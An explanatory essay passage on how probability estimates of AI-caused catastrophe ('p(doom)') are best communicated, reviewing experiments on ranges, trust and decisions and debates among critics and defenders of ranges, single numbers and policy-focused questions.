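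People may also pay little attention to how wide a range is. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested hedges in five experiments with 5,780 participants in total. In the second, halving or doubling the width of the range around an official unemployment figure made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the figure was.

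Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that readers without context couldn't tell whether a given range was wide. Few people know how precisely a government can count the unemployed. But a probability has to lie between 0% and 100%, so listeners may notice more easily that 10–90% covers most of the scale. The scale would help them less in distinguishing 0.1–1% from 0.01–5%, although the ratio of the upper bound to the lower is 50 times larger in the second range.

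### Trust in the number and in the speaker

Scientists and officials often worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. In the first of five experiments, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, while others also saw a range, such as "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000" unemployed, or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

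Average trust in the number, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.5 without a hedge, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the statement. The difference between 4.5 and 4.3 was not statistically significant. Trust in the writers of the report was the same with the range as without a hedge, and slightly lower with the statement.

Van der Bles and colleagues then combined the results of their four online experiments. The figures below are differences from an unhedged estimate, measured in standard deviations, which describe how much individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 is a large one.

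| Outcome | Estimate with a range | Estimate with a statement that it could be higher or lower |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Some loss of trust in the number is appropriate, because an uncertain figure is less reliable. Stating the uncertainty in words reduces trust more than giving a range does, possibly because the statement leaves out information rather than because it is verbal. Readers told only that the figure "could be higher or lower" have to imagine how far off it might be, whereas a range would give them a rough idea.

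A later paper by Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021), *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, supports this interpretation. It repeated the comparison during the Covid-19 pandemic, starting with an international survey of 10,519 people. People consistently found the information less trustworthy when uncertainty was mentioned but not quantified, and this effect was larger than that of giving a range. Mentioning uncertainty without quantifying it reduced trust in the source in only one of two studies, so that effect is less certain.

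Small changes in format also mattered. In the third experiment, which had 1,200 participants, some participants read that unemployment had fallen "by an estimated 116,000". The word "estimated" did not make people think the figure was less certain. Adding a range of 17,000 to 215,000 did, without significantly reducing trust in the number. But when the article gave only the range, trust in the number fell by about a third of a standard deviation. If the same is true of p(doom), "10–90%" will seem less reliable than "40%, with a range of 10–90%", although the range is the same.

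The fourth experiment used migration, a much more divisive subject in Britain. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures and the officials less, but a hedge affected them much as it did everyone else. This is consistent with Dieckmann and colleagues' finding about worldviews, because the two teams measured different things. People on both sides of an argument can lose the same small amount of trust when given a range and still disagree about which end of it is more likely.

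The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website in October 2019. About 1,500 readers of a real article saw the unemployment rate given as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The range made the figure seem slightly less certain (by 0.19 standard deviations) but had no detectable effect on trust in the number or in the statisticians.

AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about extinction, drew the broad conclusion from this work that expressing uncertainty numerically to the public "is fine" (*Paper Summary*). That is fair for official statistics, and the ranges weren't all narrow, since 215,000 is more than 12 times 17,000. But people know that a statistical office counts by a regular method, and the range describes the error in that count. A p(doom) range has no standard method behind it and often comes from someone with a financial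 interest in AI. The experiments didn't test either condition.

How confident a speaker seems may affect audiences more than whether the estimate is a range. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) separated advisors' apparent confidence from the certainty of their forecasts in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. People thought less of advisors who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a numerical probability or a range of outcomes. When choosing between two advisors, they more often picked the one who gave an uncertain forecast. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, the exception was that people disliked it when an advisor who seemed confident added "probably".

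This result implies that Hinton's remark that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate puts his credibility at more risk than his range of 10–20% does. Listeners can also infer from the remark that the evidence is poor. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, a 2022 public health paper with 6,489 participants across three experiments, found that people gave more weight to a warning of low-quality evidence than to an assurance of high-quality evidence. Hinton's remark is still accurate, and leaving it out to seem more credible would mislead people about the basis of the number.

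Extinction differs from these cases because nobody can check the advisor's record. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reviews earlier research which found that people tend to prefer overconfident advisors to well-calibrated ones when they can't easily find out who was accurate. Audiences may therefore prefer someone who declares extinction certain or impossible to a more careful speaker. An overconfident weather forecaster would soon lose that advantage.

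Rude (2023) suggests that giving a range may make an expert less credible to people who think the answer is knowable and more credible to people who think it is random. If so, the same p(doom) range could raise an expert's credibility with a listener who sees the future of AI as a matter of chance and lower it with one who thinks a competent engineer should know whether a machine is safe.

### Following advice and supporting a decision

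Trusting a forecaster is different from using the forecast. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants, most of whom predicted the results of upcoming sports games for small cash prizes. After making a prediction, each person saw a prediction from a statistical model or a human advisor and could adopt it. For example, one group learned only that the model predicted two football teams would score 45 points in total. Another group also learned that the model gave a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60.

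People followed the advice about three percentage points more often when it included an interval. The difference was statistically significant in five of the ten sports studies and went the other way in only one. In another study, 3,622 people predicted American deaths from Covid-19, and advice with an interval again appeared to have more influence. These results give little support to the fear that a range will make people ignore an estimate.

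In one study, adding an interval made both good and bad advice more persuasive. The researchers gave half the participants worse advice by randomly adding or subtracting several hits from sensible baseball forecasts, and the effect of the interval did not depend on which advice people got. This is a concern for p(doom) estimates, because a 90% interval may make the number more persuasive even if nothing supports it. People can eventually notice that sports advice is poor, which is harder with estimates of existential risk.

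Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people may use an interval to check whether their own guess is reasonable. Someone whose guess of 70 points fell outside the model's range might defer to the model. A person who puts AI risk at 1% and hears "10–90%" is in the same position, but people whose estimates are 15% and 85% can both conclude that they were right.

These participants chose between predictions and did not have to consider a dangerous action. Friedman and colleagues studied something closer to a political decision. They asked 208 national security officials and 1,458 people recruited online to consider a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to aid a foreign government's forces. Half read probabilities in words, such as "likely", and half read numbers, such as 65%. Everyone then rated their support for each action, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales.

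Online participants' support for acting was 0.45 points lower on average when probabilities were given as numbers instead of words. This goes against critics' fear that numbers make guesses look scientific and so encourage rash decisions. Among the officials, the overall difference was 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Another 199 officials read only a hostage scenario with middling odds. Their average support for the raid was 5.3 with words and 4.5 with numbers, and their support for waiting was 3.1 with words and 4.1 with numbers.

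The evidence that numerical probabilities don't encourage rashness is fairly strong, but the evidence that they make officials more cautious comes mostly from one scenario. Officials may be more cautious because they notice the 35% chance of failure more easily when they read "65%" than when they read "likely".

Caution could make officials less willing to approve either AI systems or restrictions on them. A minister deciding whether to approve a powerful new system might hesitate more on hearing "a 10% chance of extinction" than on hearing "extinction is unlikely". But the same caution could lead her to reject a costly pause if she is told it has a 65% chance of working. The experiment compared numbers with words, so it can't show whether a range would have made officials more or less cautious than a single number.

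The officials in Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiment used both a probability and separate information about its basis, which is some evidence that trained readers can use a hedge that states what an estimate is based on. But the officials had more time to think about each sentence than most people spend on a post on X.

People who produce estimates need help too. When Friedman and colleagues asked participants to estimate probabilities, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially among the least accurate. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a later study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. This result does not establish whether such brief training would help people interpret other people's estimates.

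Only one of these lines of research put ranges around a probability and examined how people later judged the forecaster. *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts* (Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic, 2010) compared intelligence forecasts that gave a range with forecasts that gave a single number. In one study, participants found a range more useful for decisions when the probability was high and a single number more useful when it was low. In hindsight, decision makers tended to blame the source less and find it more credible if it had given a range.

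People can look back on a forecast of human extinction only if extinction didn't happen. Critics could then accuse a speaker who had said 50% of raising a false alarm, while one who had said 10–90% could point to the lower end. If extinction did happen, nobody would be left to blame a speaker who had been too reassuring. A range may therefore protect a speaker's reputation in the only futures where anyone could judge her, whether or not it helped her listeners decide what to do.

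## Arguments over ranges, single numbers and no numbers

Some critics suspect that speakers give wide ranges to protect themselves. Others suspect that people who give a single number are pretending to know more than they do, and some people would rather hear no probability at all. Suppose a researcher says of existential catastrophe from AI, "I think it is 10%, but I am very unsure." One listener might want a range instead, another might want her to keep the number and explain her doubt, and a third might wish she had talked about policy.

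These listeners may be arguing about different things. Some question the sentence's honesty, saying it misleads people about what the speaker knows or believes. Some question its usefulness, saying nobody can do anything with it. Others worry about its political effect, for example that the public will dismiss the danger as a made-up statistic. A sentence can have one of these problems without having the others.

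### Whether a range is more honest

One argument for ranges is that they are more honest than single numbers. A speaker who says only "10%" claims to know enough to distinguish a 10% risk from one of 5% or 20%. She doesn't know that much, and a range discloses this.

The opening claim confuses what a number means with what people infer from it. Scott Alexander defends giving probabilities to one-off events, including AI destroying humanity this century, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. In his view, a probability doesn't describe how much the speaker knows and doesn't have to. But some listeners take a bare number for a measurement, and a speaker who expects this can mislead them even if she reports her credence accurately. She owes them a warning, which could be a range or a few words.

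A range doesn't show what the speaker is ignorant of, which weakens the claim that it discloses her ignorance. Someone who has never thought about the question could answer "2–40%", and so could someone who has studied it for ten years and found that the evidence doesn't settle it. "I am very unsure" is ambiguous in the same way. Even without a number, "I haven't read the technical work" discloses more than either.

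A range can also hide the speaker's best estimate. Suppose the researcher would bet at 35% but says "2–40%". She has said nothing false, but a listener who assumes the middle of the range will think her estimate is about 20%. If she had said "35%", he might have overrated her evidence, but he would have known her opinion. The single number would therefore be better for someone collecting opinions, though worse for someone deciding how far to trust her.

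The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* makes a more modest case for ranges. It argues that people shouldn't state a p(doom) more precisely than their calibration justifies, so most should say "somewhere between X and Y". It also argues that this is better than using words such as "probably", which different people understand differently. This is a good practical reason to prefer a range to a vague word, but it doesn't show that a range is better than a number with an explanation.

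### The charge of evasion

A speaker who gives a wide range can later claim to have been right whether things go badly or well. An AI executive who says "anywhere from 1% to 50%" also avoids offending either investors or safety staff.

Defenders can reply that most ranges rule something out. Someone who says 10–90% believes the chance of catastrophe is at least one in ten, far more than people tolerate from other technologies. That person also disagrees with both Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who puts the risk below 0.01%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose estimate is above 95% according to published lists.

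The charge is fair when the speaker would act differently at different points in the range. Suppose the executive admits that he would stop building powerful AI if he thought the risk was 50%. He hasn't stopped, so he must be acting on a lower figure that he hasn't stated. The charge is weaker against Jan Leike's 10–90%, because Rob Wiblin had offered it as a range within which his daily decisions would hardly change. A listener can test any range by asking whether the speaker would do the same thing at both ends.

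Someone can decline to give a number without being evasive. When an interviewer asked the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda for his p(doom), he declined because he wasn't particularly confident in his answer. He added that routinely asking for such quick estimates makes the numbers seem more important than they are. He gave his reasons, though listeners learned nothing about the size of the risk.

### The case for a single number

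Defenders of single numbers point out that people who avoid numbers usually end up using words that also imply probabilities. Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, makes this argument against Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She objects to their calling the risk from AI "negligible". Her objection is a little unfair, since they wrote only that policies should help even if the risk is negligible. But they also wrote that restricting AI development is "likely" to increase existential risk, and Hickman reasonably asks by how much.

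The LessWrong writer who gives his unadjusted p(doom) as 100% replies that vague words do less harm than vague numbers. A listener who hears "I'm worried about AI" knows that he has learned little, but one who hears "40%" may not notice that he doesn't know which event the number refers to. One reader answered that some AI safety researchers seem cheerful and, if asked, call the risk "high", as a climate scientist might about global warming. Until someone asks for a number, the reader said, they don't reveal that they expect to be killed.

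The argument that numbers allow comparison has the same weakness. In an example from the comments on *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Alice says 90% because she thinks humanity will very probably lose control of its future. Bob agrees, but he takes "doom" to mean that AI kills everyone, so he says 5% and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that he expects humans to stay in control, so she mistakes a disagreement about whether losing control is acceptable for one about what will happen.

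Numbers are more clearly useful for checking whether a person's views are consistent. Hickman imagines that you put the risk at one in a million and she puts it at 10%. Then a cyberattack that relies on AI shuts down the US power grid for a day. You had given such an attack a 1% chance and raise your estimate of the risk to one in a thousand, while she had given it an 80% chance and raises hers only to 10.2%.

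Hickman's own figures are consistent if she would have dropped to 9.2% without an attack, but the figures she gives you are not. A 1% chance of ending up at one in a thousand requires an original estimate of at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the one in a million you started with. You could consistently have moved to one in 10,000 at most. The error helps her case, because nobody could have found it if she had written that you went from "extremely unlikely" to "very unlikely".

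A series of numbers can also show a trend. On December 15, 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their estimate was 45% on January 28 and 70% on February 11, and Russia invaded on February 24. Over the same weeks, one headline said Moscow "probably" wouldn't move, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and another headline said it would not happen. Hickman thinks forecasts of AI risk could be useful in the same way. AI forecasts would be harder to interpret, because the Ukraine forecasters could follow troop movements and learned the outcome within weeks.

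### One useful bit

The podcaster Liron Shapira asks guests on his show, Doom Debates, for their p(doom), and gives his own as 50% in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*. He grants that if nearly everyone were between 10% and 90%, arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of a debate. But he says more than a third of his guests fall outside that range. Some reject the question, and others give a figure such as 0.1%, which he considers crazy. He therefore thinks the question yields about one bit of useful information, which is whether the guest is inside 10–90%.

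The answer to a yes-or-no question gives one bit of information when both answers are equally likely. If a third of guests fall outside the range, the answer gives 0.92 bits, so Shapira's estimate is about right for his show. In a group where 5% of people fall outside, it would give 0.29 bits.

Shapira's best example suggests that asking for someone's p(doom) can provide more than one bit of useful information. In a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball, Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90% and Ball put his below 0.1%. Shapira thinks this difference explained most of their disagreement about policy. But knowing only whether each estimate was within 10–90% would put both men in the same group, so listeners also needed to know which side of the range each estimate was on. Their policy views could also have influenced their estimates, since a person who dislikes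 regulation may be quicker to accept a low one.

The researcher at 10% would leave the range if she moved to 9%, even though her view would have hardly changed and would still be far from Ball's.

*In partial defence of p(doom)* proposes a similar way of sorting people who build AI at the leading companies. If someone says 80%, the author talks to them about what a person in their job should do. If they say less than 1%, the author assumes that they probably don't know the arguments. That assumption is unreliable, because the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament spent months on the arguments and most of them still put extinction by 2100 below 1%. The author's main use of the number, as a way to get to the question "Why?", is easier to defend.

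### Numbers without a basis

In their 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor object to using forecasts of AI risk in public policy, though not to making them as an academic exercise or to help private companies. They say that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, any sensible person would ask for their evidence. They think people have forgotten to ask for it when the subject is AI.

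Narayanan and Kapoor recognize three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic. An insurer can use past accidents among similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. A forecaster with a good theory can calculate the answer. In one story, Sherlock Holmes works out that a burglar is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts, and from this calculates exactly a two-thirds chance of catching him. A forecaster with neither past cases nor a theory can only ask people to trust her judgment because of her record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI extinction has no close precedents and no reliable theory, and that forecasters' records on other questions are little help in judging their estimates of it. They call these estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

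The estimates vary widely, as they might if they expressed feelings. In the tournament, the middle half of AI experts' probabilities for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and a quarter of superforecasters gave a figure close to zero.

Hickman replies that many serious risks lack a clear reference class. She cites James Acton, a nuclear policy expert, who compared forecasting the use of nuclear weapons to predicting the 2024 US election from results before 1804. He thought people should try anyway, because they learn which events would raise or lower the danger. This is a good reason to make forecasts, but it doesn't show that a government can rely on the resulting figure, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

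Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024) accuses them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. This charge is mostly wrong, because they say they largely agree with Alexander that unique events can have probabilities. They object that these particular probabilities have very little basis.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue from political legitimacy. In a liberal democracy, they say, the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government bans companies from releasing models that anyone can download, it has to explain to the people who benefit from those models why they should give them up, and telling them that experts put the risk at 10% doesn't explain it. More accurate forecasters wouldn't fully solve this problem, because citizens are entitled to reasons as well as results.

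A minister could, however, give the reasons and use the 10% only to sum up how convincing she finds them. She could also point out that allowing development exposes people to danger based on another controversial belief, that the danger is small. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in a footnote that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. That is a respectable political principle, but it needs a separate justification because it doesn't follow from the unreliability of the forecasts.

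Narayanan and Kapoor's remaining complaint is that numbers give guesses false authority. They say experts turn vague fears into precise figures, which officials then turn back into vague fears, so they would "cut the charade of quantification". They prefer the bluntness of the Center for AI Safety's Statement on AI Risk, which gives no probability, though they disagree with the statement. Their worry about false authority is plausible when a headline gives only a percentage. They want forecasters to explain their methods and evidence, not to stop publishing, and they think officials should ignore surveys that simply combine researchers' guesses.

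### Unreliable in both directions

Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay, accepted that the forecasts are unreliable but asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could then be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. He argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can assume that it is low, and that policies should help whether the risk is high or negligible. He didn't conclude that governments should restrict AI.

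Some policies meet both conditions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a later essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend early warning systems, whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reporting and more research on risks. These make sense whether the risk is 0.01% or 50%, so the case for them doesn't depend on an exact p(doom). *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* reaches a similar conclusion, though it starts from greater concern about the risk. It argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive calls for urgent research and precautions.

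Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that other choices do depend on the risk. Spreading powerful models widely would help society defend itself if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, but it could make a superintelligence harder to control. Keeping such models in a few hands would have the opposite effects. They think a compromise is unlikely to work, and advise governments to promote open models cautiously for now while preparing to change course.

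That advice implies an upper limit on the probability. Suppose open models prevent 2 units of harm if AI stays ordinary and cause 50 units if it doesn't. Promoting them is then worthwhile only if the chance of the dangerous case is below 2/(2 + 50), or about 3.8%. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation on the grounds that nobody can measure the harms either. But a government still has to choose, and if it accepts those stakes and promotes open models to reduce harm, it is acting as though the risk is below 3.8%, whatever it says about probabilities.

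They also warn about a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. If extinction counts as almost infinitely bad, any chance of it outweighs every other concern. But another of their readers noted that "extremely unlikely" can mean anything from 2% to 0.0001%. A government might prepare for a 2% risk, as people prepare for a house fire, and ignore a 0.0001% risk. It needs at least a rough number to tell which it faces.

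### Asking about policy instead

Yudkowsky is far more worried than Narayanan and Kapoor, but he also dislikes p(doom). He had spent two decades telling people at parties to stop exchanging made-up dates for the arrival of advanced AI, and felt p(doom) had taken their place. He thinks the number works as "some sort of weird astrological sign", a mark of identity that makes it harder to think calmly about the facts. He also objects that the probability depends on what people do, that two people with the same number may picture completely different futures, and that most people have never been trained to give probabilities.

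Yudkowsky's most unusual objection is that forcing an intuition into a number may damage the intuition. In 2008 he advised against making up probabilities by methods that don't involve numbers. A commenter who had often seen him make this claim had never found a full defense of it, and thought the benefits of stating numbers outweighed the harm because people can use them to check their beliefs for consistency.

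Another commenter found the exercise useful in private but misleading in conversation. If two people each have a list of numbers and tell each other only that the average is seven, they will probably think they agree, even though their lists may have no numbers in common. Talking further would reveal the difference, but few people do that on social media.

Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy that is both necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction than for a probability. The answer could be anything from "nothing" to a worldwide halt enforced by treaty, and it tells a listener much more about how the speaker thinks the danger works. A reader recalled an argument about the value of free speech that was unproductive until he described the rules he wanted for social media, and the other man agreed with them. The question would also have helped with Jacob Coxon's warning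 in September 2026. Forlini (2026) complains in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon failed to say what people are supposed to do about it.

The substitute is also ambiguous. It doesn't specify whether the policy belongs to one government, to the United Nations or to the heads of the leading laboratories. There may be no single policy that is both necessary and sufficient, because several might work. "Prevent" could mean cutting the risk to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. One commenter remembered Yudkowsky saying elsewhere that he would accept any solution with a 50% chance of doom or less, though nobody produced the source.

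A defender compared the question to asking how to fix a door. "Replace the hinge" is a good answer, and demanding the probability that it will work would be pedantic. A critic replied that predicting the future is much harder than fixing doors. In 1920, for example, nobody could have confidently named the minimum policy that would keep Germany from invading France for the next 50 years.

Adding a number to Yudkowsky's question makes it less ambiguous. Someone who asks "What policy would get the risk below 1%?" is still asking for a mechanism, but also specifies how much safety they have in mind. Another commenter takes a similar position. He thinks people who work on AI takeover should give an overall probability that it will happen, but he most values figures that depend on what precautions people take and on facts about AI that nobody knows yet.

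### Forecasting one's own choices

The LessWrong writer who gives 100% also thinks p(doom) encourages fatalism. He asks readers for the probability that they will say "Zimbabwe" aloud in the next minute. The question sounds odd because they can decide whether to say it. In another example, a man tells his wife he sees an 8% chance of divorce within five years. She takes this as a lack of commitment and says 14%, which worries him in turn. Likewise, when the head of an AI company predicts that rivals won't slow down, they may conclude that he doesn't intend to either.

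Readers replied that people can predict their own choices and still make them. A school football captain whose team faces professionals can expect to lose and still try hard to win. One reader added that p(doom) would differ by less than 0.01 percentage points between his best and worst possible choices, so for him p(doom) might as well be a fact about the world. The same is true of most individuals, but not of a president, a laboratory head or an electorate.

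The writer proposes attaching conditions to the number. In another exchange on LessWrong, a reader gave a 7% chance that any human will be alive in 100 years, and 98% if all AI research somehow stopped. A critic of p(doom) replied that this was "not misleading at all", because it contained the details that a bare number leaves out. The difference of 91 percentage points also shows how much the reader thinks a halt would improve the chance of survival, which is what a politician would most need to know.

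Without conditions, even a low number can give the wrong impression. The writer has met people whose p(doom) is low because they are sure that humanity will see the danger and slow down. Suppose the researcher at 10% is one of them. She gives an 80% chance to an international pause, after which the risk would be 1%, and puts the risk without a pause at 46%:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 46% = 10%

She may favor a pause more strongly than someone whose estimate is 30% but who thinks a pause would change nothing. If politicians took her 10% as a reason to relax, and the chance of a pause dropped to 20%, her estimate would rise to 37%.

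Conditions are easier to state for some dangers than for others. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers observed that astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. There is no such baseline for AI, because AI would not exist without human activity, and companies try to make their systems controllable just to make them useful. The condition "if the race continues" is therefore vaguer than it sounds, but it is still better than giving no condition.

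### Winning or losing the public

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King argues against quoting such probabilities, mainly on political grounds. He thinks that because most people find explicit probabilities strange, and many find the idea of AI killing everyone strange, combining the two makes both easy to reject. Opponents call the number made up, and the conversation turns into an argument about probability theory. He points out that campaigners persuaded the world to take climate change and nuclear war seriously without depending on such numbers. He also thinks p(doom) has become a sign of group membership for one side, and that the other side attacks it by dismissing everyone with a high number as a "doomer".

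A commenter replied that believing AI may kill everyone marks a person as part of a group far more strongly than giving a number does, and is much easier to mock. Dropping p(doom) would leave that belief in place. The commenter also doubted that describing the risk in plain language would avoid the dispute. If a campaigner says only that AI is risky, an opponent can answer that every technology is risky and people are still here. The campaigner would then find it hard to respond without saying how large the risk is.

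Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, defends the term because it is catchy enough to make people think about a danger they would otherwise ignore. The writer who fears fatalism agrees that it has probably done this, but thinks other phrases and charts could do the same with less confusion.

These are claims about what persuades people, and nobody in the dispute offers much evidence for them. King labels his essay "complete speculation". The September 2026 episode doesn't clearly support either side, because Coxon's post spread widely without a probability, and Evan Hubinger's 10% figure then spread with it.

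### The same sentence, rewritten

Each position implies a different way to improve "I think it is 10%, but I am very unsure." The same researcher could write all of the versions below.

| Who might rewrite it | New version | What a listener still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who prefers ranges | "Somewhere between 2% and 40%." | Where in the range she would bet |
| Someone who prefers single numbers | "10%." | How easily she would change her mind |
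| Shapira | "Inside 10–90%." | Whether she is at 10% or 90% |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, for an official | "These are my reasons for worrying. I have no number that should guide policy." | Whether she finds the reasons slightly or very convincing |
| Yudkowsky | "A worldwide halt to building more powerful AI would prevent it, and nothing less would." | How likely she thinks it is without a halt |
| King, for the public | "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology." | Whether the odds are 1% or 90% |
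| The writer who fears fatalism | "20% if the race continues, 2% if countries agree to slow down." | How likely she thinks an agreement is |

Each version is honest if she believes it. The last one is consistent with her original 10% if she gives an agreement a 56% chance. Gregory Lewis would have her keep the 10% and say how much it might change with more work, and Andrew Lohn would ask how strong her evidence is on each side.

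Several of these changes can be combined. She could tell an official, "I put extinction from AI by 2100 at 20% if the race continues and 2% if countries agree to slow down, and I think an agreement is slightly more likely than not. I'm mostly guessing, but better tests for deception in AI systems could change my mind." This gives the official an event, a deadline, a policy and a research program. It would take about 20 seconds to say on television, though an editor could still cut it to "20%" for a headline.
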